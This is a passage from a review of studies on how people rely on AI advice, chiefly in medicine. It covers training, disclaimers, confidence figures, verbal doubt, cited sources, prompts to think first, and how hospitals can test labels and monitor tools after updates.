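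### Building the lesson into the chatbot

A course teaches people before they start work, whereas another Lahore trial gave doctors nudges during use. Goh and colleagues had also suggested ready-made prompts, which don't depend on what anyone remembers from a course. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried this with a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their standing instructions told it to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

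The trial used Goh and colleagues' cases and marking scheme. Of the 70 US clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the chatbot, and could then revise them.

Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which is not a significant difference. The 43 clinicians' first answers, which served as the baseline, scored 75%. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on how the paper calculates it, and neither group's score differed significantly from that.

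In the earlier trial, clinicians without AI had scored about the same and GPT-4 alone had done slightly better, so a stronger model probably doesn't explain the larger gain. Everett and colleagues credit the tailored workflow. That is plausible, but they randomised only whether clinicians answered before or after using the AI, and no group used an ordinary chatbot. Their clinicians also had more experience with chatbots than those in the earlier trial, watched a short demonstration and heard a reminder that the AI could be wrong. In the group that answered first, some of the gain may have come from looking at each case twice.

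The AI also did some harm. In the group that answered first, the marks for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after clinicians consulted the AI, and rose in 52. Nobody had planted errors, so this group's results are a better guide to ordinary use than the Lahore trial, at least for a model as old as GPT-4, which was almost two years old when the trial began.

The order of work affected the AI as well as the clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The clinician's answer seems to have influenced the model, even though it was instructed to disregard it. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use and may make a mistaken doctor more confident.

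This suggests that any course could teach users to write down their own answer before consulting the chatbot, so that its answer doesn't replace their thinking, and then to give it only the facts of the case. The trial did not test that combination. The AI-first group gave the chatbot only the facts but had no answer of their own to compare with its answer, and the other group told the chatbot what they had concluded.

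### Members of the public

Doctors can often tell which facts about a patient matter, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom can't. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

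When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people without a chatbot.

In the conversations, people left out details that the model needed, and they often failed to pick out a correct suggestion when it gave one. A short lesson might therefore teach the public to describe every symptom, including when it began and how it has changed, and to ask which possibility is the most dangerous. Nobody in this experiment received such a lesson, so its effect is unknown.

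All three models date from the spring of 2024, and a current model might do more to make up for an incomplete description, for instance by asking what else the person has noticed. Better medical knowledge would not be enough, since the models already recognised nearly all the conditions (94.9%) when they had the facts. A hospital can require its staff to take a course, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public can't assume that its users have taken one. The company would do better to build the questions into the chatbot and test it with people who have had no training.

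## Informing users at the moment of use

A message beside an AI's answer can reach people with no training and remind trained users of what they learned. Developers have five main options.

| What appears | How it is meant to help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes" | People take more care with every answer | It is the same beside right and wrong answers |
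| A confidence figure, such as "85%" | People know which answers to check | Wrong answers may have high figures too |
| Doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but" | People get the same warning without numbers | The words may not match the model's confidence |
| A source | People can check the answer | People may accept a source that doesn't prove the answer |
| A prompt to think first | People form their own view | It takes time, and people dislike it |

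A message can raise both RAIR and RSR only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or gets them to check the answers themselves. If it only makes them warier, they will reject more advice, both good and bad.

### General disclaimers

If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, a user who doubts them all will doubt 90 correct answers.

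Disclaimers had become rare in AI models' answers to medical questions by 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted explicit statements that the model is not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

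Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rarely added disclaimers where they might have mattered most. It included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of its answers about other images. Weighting the four models equally would give an average of about 10%.

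Companies have since replaced these models, so the counts can't show how often chatbots give medical disclaimers now. The team also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so it would have missed any notice that an app displays around the chat window.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, but they did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. If people ignore disclaimers, losing them has harmed users little. The school experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt that disclaimers help, because a whole text on ChatGPT's limits did not significantly reduce students' overreliance and made them reject more good advice. Sharma and colleagues also suggest adapting disclaimers to the seriousness of the case, which would show users when a mistake could do serious harm but not when one is likely.

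### Confidence figures

A confidence score can vary between answers, so it can direct a user's attention to particular ones. In the experiment with beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer with an adjusted confidence score did better than they or the AI did alone.

Users need confidence figures that are well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The second property is called discrimination. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is no more help than a disclaimer because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, which here shows how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

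*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for language models and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. These are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but many wrong answers still have high confidence. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, but it must also withhold more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would keep at most about 37 right ones and two wrong ones. A user who accepted only high-confidence answers would lose just as many right ones. The confidence figure is more useful for deciding which answers to check than which to throw away.

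### Learning from an underconfident AI

People are often badly calibrated too. Someone who overestimates their own accuracy will overrule good advice, whatever figure appears beside it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can become better calibrated by observing an AI's probabilities.

The 300 participants, all novices, looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. They took the final test without the AI or feedback.

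Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the display differed between three groups:

- One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate AI.
- Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and so were mostly near 0% or 100%.
- The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the original, poorly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often those cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The error hardly changed in the other groups.

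This happened because the novices started out overconfident. They classified only about 70% of cells correctly, yet almost half of their answers were probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more. The corrected probabilities were that extreme for more than 80% of cells. This was appropriate for an AI that was 94% accurate, but it gave the novices no reason to moderate their own answers. The original probabilities were closer to what the novices' accuracy justified, and people who saw them began to give less extreme answers.

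They did not learn which cells were hard. If someone who is right 70% of the time lowers their stated confidence from 95% to 75% on every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 5, even though they judge each cell as before. The results fit this kind of overall shift. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. After removing the effect of any overall shift, a further analysis found that people's answers revealed only slightly more about the cells, by about the same amount in each group.

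The experiment covered one task, one AI and one session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other work. Experts who already doubt themselves might become worse calibrated if they copied an underconfident AI.

Participants also took the final test without the AI, so the result doesn't show that poorly calibrated figures help people decide when to follow an AI. Such figures could easily do harm. If a display says 70% for cells on which the AI is right 95% of the time, a user who is right 80% of the time has good reason to overrule it and will usually be wrong. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's displayed probabilities were more extreme. It recommends keeping the true probability available and disclosing any version adjusted for teaching. A training programme could use the adjusted figures, but a tool used at work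 should show the calibrated ones.

### Doubt in words

Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose this way. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it computed for possible answers. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

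| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own figures separated the two fairly well, but the explanations did not convey that information.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The team chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Readers accustomed to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy, and the overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The choice of questions matters less for the comparison in the table, because the models' figures and the readers' estimates covered the same answers.

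In a second experiment, the team varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and the shortest versions had about nine, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. A developer who makes answers longer may therefore increase overreliance even if the facts in them stay the same.

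The team then analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because they knew too little to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Warnings about fake hotel reviews had failed for the same reason. Outside the experiment, people could have looked up the answers.

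In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some groups, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

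| | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, general doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", made people significantly more accurate than no doubt. General doubt, such as "It's not clear", did not, but the difference in accuracy between the two doubt groups was not significant, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again, which is a disadvantage for the company.

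The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so doubt was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. The doubt helped because people took more care. In the first-person group, people searched the web for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without. They were about equally accurate on both, at 76% and 74%, which suggests that the doubt made them warier of the whole system.

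That wariness helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, doubt expressed at random would nearly always fall on right answers, and people would waste time or reject good advice. Even with first-person doubt, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI, who also finished sooner. The delay per answer was modest. The general-doubt group took about 23 seconds longer when the answer expressed doubt, and the first-person group showed no significant difference.

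Developers who express confidence in words also need to test the exact phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. People relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a phrase that leads almost everyone to reject an answer is a poor choice when the answer is 40% likely to be right and the user's own guess would be worse.

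### Sources beside the answer

Citing a source should help where expressing doubt in words does not, because people can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what doctors do with cited sources in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds, and cites them. In this study, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

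The 46 physicians, who worked in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. They chose an answer alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across all 736 decisions, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

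RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. Both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

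When physicians saw support, they gained 93 right answers by following CORA and lost 15. When they saw none, they gained 17 and lost two. (The other six right answers that physicians abandoned were ones CORA had agreed with, so following it can't explain them.)

If physicians had been as sceptical of answers that appeared supported as they were of those that didn't, they would have made about 41 corrections instead of 93 and introduced about two errors instead of 15. Apparent support was therefore associated with about 52 extra corrections and 13 extra errors, or four extra corrections for each extra error.

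This ratio would not hold everywhere. Apparent support raised the rate of switching by 43 percentage points when CORA was right and by 57 when it was wrong. If the effect is the same elsewhere, apparent support does more good than harm only when the AI is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements in which either the AI or the user is right. CORA was right in 171 of 219 such disagreements, or 78%. A specialist who is right in half of such disagreements would lose more correct answers than they gained.

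Physicians also rejected CORA's right answer in 61 cases and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one in 17. If they had always accepted its answer, they would have been right 644 times instead of 608. But giving up a right diagnosis may be the more serious mistake, because the tool has then caused an error that would not otherwise have happened. Chanda and colleagues consider this kind of mistake more dangerous.

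No passage could have proved a wrong answer, but the team thinks passages on the right topic misled physicians by making the answer look well founded. For example, a passage may confirm that a drug treats a skin disease when the question is whether a pregnant patient can take it. A doctor who checks only that the passage mentions the drug and the disease will find apparent support for the wrong answer.

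The study can't show that the citations caused these changes. The researchers did not randomly assign supporting passages, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have rated them more generously. No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look alone. The RSR of 35% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even randomly selected citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers. That supports a causal effect on trust, though the participants were not experts.

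In ordinary use, people probably read sources less carefully than CORA's users, who had to rate every passage and saw the relevant sentences highlighted. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for about a third of the AI's answers but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

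Chanda and colleagues suggest that developers try marking whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, warning users when the search found little, and requiring an explicit check before a user changes an answer.

### Prompts to think first

That last suggestion is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that the user thinks the case through. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI, such as checklists or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

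*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites this work as showing that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chooses its design by user ratings may therefore reject the one that prevents the most errors.

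The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. Prompting people to pause doesn't ensure that they use the time to think.

Having people answer before they see the AI's analysis does not guarantee a better result either. In the trial of a customised GPT-4 described earlier, clinicians who had to answer first did no better than those who saw the analysis first.

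The time a prompt takes matters most when it appears on every answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a prompt takes 30 seconds and helps the user catch half of the errors it appears on. Showing it on every answer takes 50 minutes and catches five errors, or one every ten minutes. Showing it only on the 20 least confident answers takes ten minutes. If those answers include six of the errors, the user catches three, or about one every three minutes, but gets no prompt on the other four.

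Another Lahore trial tested a signal that points doctors to doubtful answers in this way. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The design was partly the same as in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, but here every physician faced the errors, and the researchers randomly chose who also received a "nudge".

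The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence score for the particular recommendation, with a traffic light. It did not force them to do anything. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

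Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The score depends heavily on the final diagnosis, because the most accurate one earns 18 points and each correct supporting or opposing finding earns one, according to Syfrah (2026), another site that carries the registry entry.

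This is better evidence than most for a message at the moment of use, because the researchers assigned it at random and the participants were doctors. But everyone in the nudged group got both parts, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. If the light alone produced the effect, a hospital could leave out the general figure. The score also doesn't measure time. The plan allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, and a doctor in a busy clinic would have much less time to investigate a red light.

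The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes, so they may have been easy for other models to detect. When a model makes a real mistake, models with similar training may make the same one, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. All three could then be confident in a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would see a green light beside it. Before relying on such a signal, a hospital should measure how often the light is green beside the model's real mistakes.

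## Testing whether the information worked, and keeping it current

A hospital can check a traffic-light indicator against the model's past mistakes without involving doctors. But to find out whether the indicator, a label or a course improves doctors' decisions, the hospital has to test each one on people.

### A test that a hospital or firm could run

Suppose a hospital has written a one-page label for its lung-scan tool, warning that the tool misses small lesions on images from older scanners. It could test the label in five steps:

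1. Choose at random which radiologists receive the label. Everyone uses the same tool on the same scans.
2. Ask each radiologist to judge each scan alone, and record the answer and how confident they are.
3. Show the tool's result, and record the final answer and confidence.
4. Include enough scans on which the tool is wrong, some from older scanners and some from newer ones.
5. Compare the final answers with the confirmed diagnoses, counting separately the scans that the tool got right and wrong.

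The first step is to vary what people know about the AI. Many chatbot trials varied only whether people had access to it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave everyone the same access but varied the information. Everyone chose a pension portfolio, saw a language model's recommendation and could then revise their choice, but only some saw a short rationale for the recommendation. Any difference between the groups comes from the rationale. A firm could test a warning for its insurance clerks in the same way.

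In studies of a tool, the same people often read the same cases with and without it. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is guidance for makers of image-reading software, recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers don't remember the cases. A gap doesn't work for testing a label, because a radiologist who has learned a useful warning should still know it a month later. The hospital therefore needs two groups of people, one with the label and one without. If colleagues share a reading room and talk about the label, the hospital should randomise whole sites rather than individuals.

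Recording a first answer lets the hospital calculate RAIR and RSR, but it can also change how people work, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. If the tool normally shows its marks at once, the hospital could add two groups that give no first answer, one with the label and one without.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) recorded people's confidence in both of their answers. If a radiologist and the tool miss the same lesion, a rise in the radiologist's confidence from the first answer to the second would suggest that the tool had reinforced the mistake. Neither ratio can show this.

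The images from newer scanners show whether the label makes people less alert to failures that aren't on it. The hospital also needs images from older scanners that the tool got right, so that nobody can get a perfect score by rejecting every result from an older scanner.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which the AI gave wrong advice on 25% of trials. The researchers scored people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. People followed the advice more often when it was presented in some ways than in others, but they told right advice from wrong about equally well in all of them. If the researchers had scored only the responses to wrong advice, the presentation that led people to follow the advice least would have looked best.

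Readers should also check which cases each percentage is based on. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first. If those cases include many in which the AI was also right, the figure is a poor measure of how people handle wrong advice. For example, if the AI was wrong in 5% of those cases, a rate of 1.7% would mean that teams accepted about a third of its wrong answers.

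### Why 50 cases are too few

If a tool is right 95% of the time, 50 randomly chosen scans will contain an average of 2.5 errors, and about one set in 13 will contain none. That gives two or three chances to see whether a radiologist follows wrong advice. If the radiologist would have been right alone on 80% of the scans the tool gets wrong, only about two scans can show whether they abandon a right answer for a wrong one. With two such scans, their RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

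Recruiting more radiologists doesn't solve this. Twenty radiologists would make about 50 decisions after seeing wrong advice, but all on the same two or three scans. If the tumour on one of those scans is obvious, everyone will seem good at resisting the tool's wrong advice.

The hospital would need 400 scans to include 20 errors at the natural rate, and at three minutes a scan, each person would take 20 hours to read them. Researchers therefore usually enrich the set by deliberately including a higher proportion of errors. With 15 errors among 50 scans, the same radiologist would have about 12 chances to keep a right answer.

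Enriching the test with errors makes it less realistic. People may notice that the tool is often wrong and become warier than they would be at work, where months of right answers have made them less watchful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports a prediction, made before the experiment, that people who saw more errors would use the AI less and that errors on easy tasks would put them off most. It cites a study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as easy.

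Enrichment can also make the label untrue for the test, as when the label gives the tool's accuracy as 95% but the tool is only 70% accurate on the test cases. The hospital could tell both groups that difficult cases are more common in the test than usual, without saying how many there are.

The overall score from an enriched test can lead to the wrong decision. For example, the label might make radiologists better at catching the tool's mistakes but slightly more likely to reject its correct answers.

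| Right final answers | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool is right | 96% | 93% |
| When the tool is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Overall, if the tool is wrong in 30% of cases | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| Overall, if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases | 93.2% | 91.4% |

The label raises accuracy in the test but would lower it in the clinic. With these figures, it raises accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than 13% of cases.

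In 1,000 ordinary scans, the label would prevent ten mistakes on scans that the tool got wrong and cause about 28 on scans that the tool got right. The hospital might still want it if most of the prevented mistakes are missed cancers and most of the new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans. This calculation assumes that people behave the same way at both error rates. Enrichment makes that doubtful, so the hospital should check the result in daily use.

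### A stress test with 27 radiologists

The FDA uses the term "stress test" for a study of past cases with more challenging images than clinicians normally see. The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), was a different kind of stress test, in which participants received far more wrong advice than a real tool would give.

Their 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

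| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown that experience gave some protection, or that this protection was limited. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

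The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. These differences could push the result either way, because the frequent errors may have made the radiologists warier than they would be in a clinic, while the lack of real consequences may have made them less careful.

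The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right without one. Unless those 12 were much harder than the rest, most of the drop came from the suggestions. But wrong advice from a person might have caused a similar drop. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

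The experiment also can't show what information would have helped. Dratsch suggested displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the study didn't compare any of these.

In a small eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion*, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. A label that covers only false alarms would leave out the risk that readers miss cases they would have caught without the AI.

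Stress tests are designed to find harm, so researchers need a trial in ordinary care to show whether a tool does more good than harm overall. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in the same review, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. They may still have followed some wrong advice, but the benefit in detection was larger. A hospital can use a stress test to decide what to warn about, and a trial like this to decide whether to use the tool.

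### Why surveys and quizzes are poor substitutes

It is much cheaper to ask people whether they liked a label, whether they trust the tool, or what they remember.

Satisfaction can be highest where protection is weakest, as it often was with prompts to think first.

A trust rating is hard to interpret without knowing how good the tool is. If a hospital writes an accurate label for a poor tool, trust should fall. The average rating may also stay the same even though the label has worked as intended, because people have learned to trust the tool more on newer scanners and less on older ones.

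A quiz tests whether people can recall a warning when asked about it. During a shift, a radiologist has to notice without prompting that a scan came from an older scanner, remember the warning and search the image again. People who are good at the task may also use the AI poorly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams' skill at answering questions didn't predict their skill at using AI. Some strong teams rejected too much good advice, some weak ones accepted too much bad advice, and middling teams balanced the two best.

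These measures can still help explain a disappointing result. If the label made no difference to decisions, the hospital can check whether people opened it, could state the warning, and could pick out the scans it covered, since each failure needs a different remedy.

### Reporting the first use with patients

After a laboratory test, a hospital may try the tool and its label with a few clinicians and real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out what such a study should report. Their checklist, DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts in 18 countries and has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Several of the AI items concern users and what they learned:

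- which version of the system they used
- what training they had received
- how much they used the system, and whether they used it as intended
- how often they agreed with it, why they departed from it, and when it changed their minds
- how their performance changed with experience
- what changes developers made to the system during the study, and when

The experts left users' trust and the interpretability of the output off the checklist because clinical AI has no accepted way to measure either. They also made a comparison group optional, since these studies are usually too small to show whether a tool works. A study can therefore follow the whole checklist without showing that its training helped. The checklist covers reporting, so a researcher who didn't measure learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why.

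Reports often lack this information. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies against the DECIDE-AI checklist and found that they covered 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. Ten of the 19 were published by the end of May 2022, the month DECIDE-AI appeared, so most of the studies were done before researchers had the checklist.

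### What to log in daily use

Once a tool is in general use, its software can record how people respond to it.

| What to log | What it can reveal | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, when a user rejects the AI's result | The kinds of case on which users and the AI disagree | The AI may have been right |
| Reversals, when a user changes a first answer after seeing the AI's | When the AI changes people's minds | Someone must record a first answer, which takes time |
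| Openings of the label, by job and date | Whether it reaches the ward, the purchasing committee or nobody | People can open a document without using it |
| Confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of cases | Whether the final decisions were right | Confirmation can take months |

A count of openings would have supplied evidence that both sides lacked in the US dispute over source attributes.

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 results and 50 are wrong. One department overrides those 50, and another overrides 50 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes disagreement and override rates as possible safety indicators, but says that researchers still need to validate them. The hospital has to check a sample of cases to find out who was right. The sample has to include some cases in which the radiologist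 accepted an all-clear, or the hospital will never learn about lesions that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

The log can also influence people's decisions. If the software asks for a reason only when someone overrides it, accepting the result is quicker. Asking for a reason after a few randomly chosen acceptances would reduce that difference.

Developers can test the logging before any clinician takes part. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a test system in which simulated psychologists respond to an AI's estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress. Each log entry records the AI's estimate, the action taken, the final decision and the time. This is a good way to find a broken button or a missing field, but not to predict people's behaviour. The paper reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%, but the simulator's rules turn unlikely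 overrides into acceptances, so the result may reflect those rules more than how psychologists would behave.

A hospital should also check occasionally how well people work without the tool, because a warning helps only those who can reach a better answer themselves. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to find growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres adopted it to 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients.

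### When a better model makes a team worse

Even if the label works and radiologists learn where the tool fails, an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

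Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can do harm. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are elderly. The old model makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients. The doctor accepts its predictions for the elderly and checks the rest, catching 40 mistakes, so ten remain. The new model makes only 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients. She still accepts its predictions for them, so all 20 remain. The team now makes twice as many mistakes as before, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many. If someone told her to check the predictions for elderly patients instead, and she caught the same share of mistakes, only four would remain.

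Bansal and colleagues tested this with Marvin, the AI in the assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small ones. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. Workers who faced new errors scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again. The experiment didn't compare ways of announcing an update, so it doesn't show how much a notice would have helped.

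The researchers measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained pairs of models on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, giving the second model 25 times as many examples as the first. The second model always ranked cases better, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

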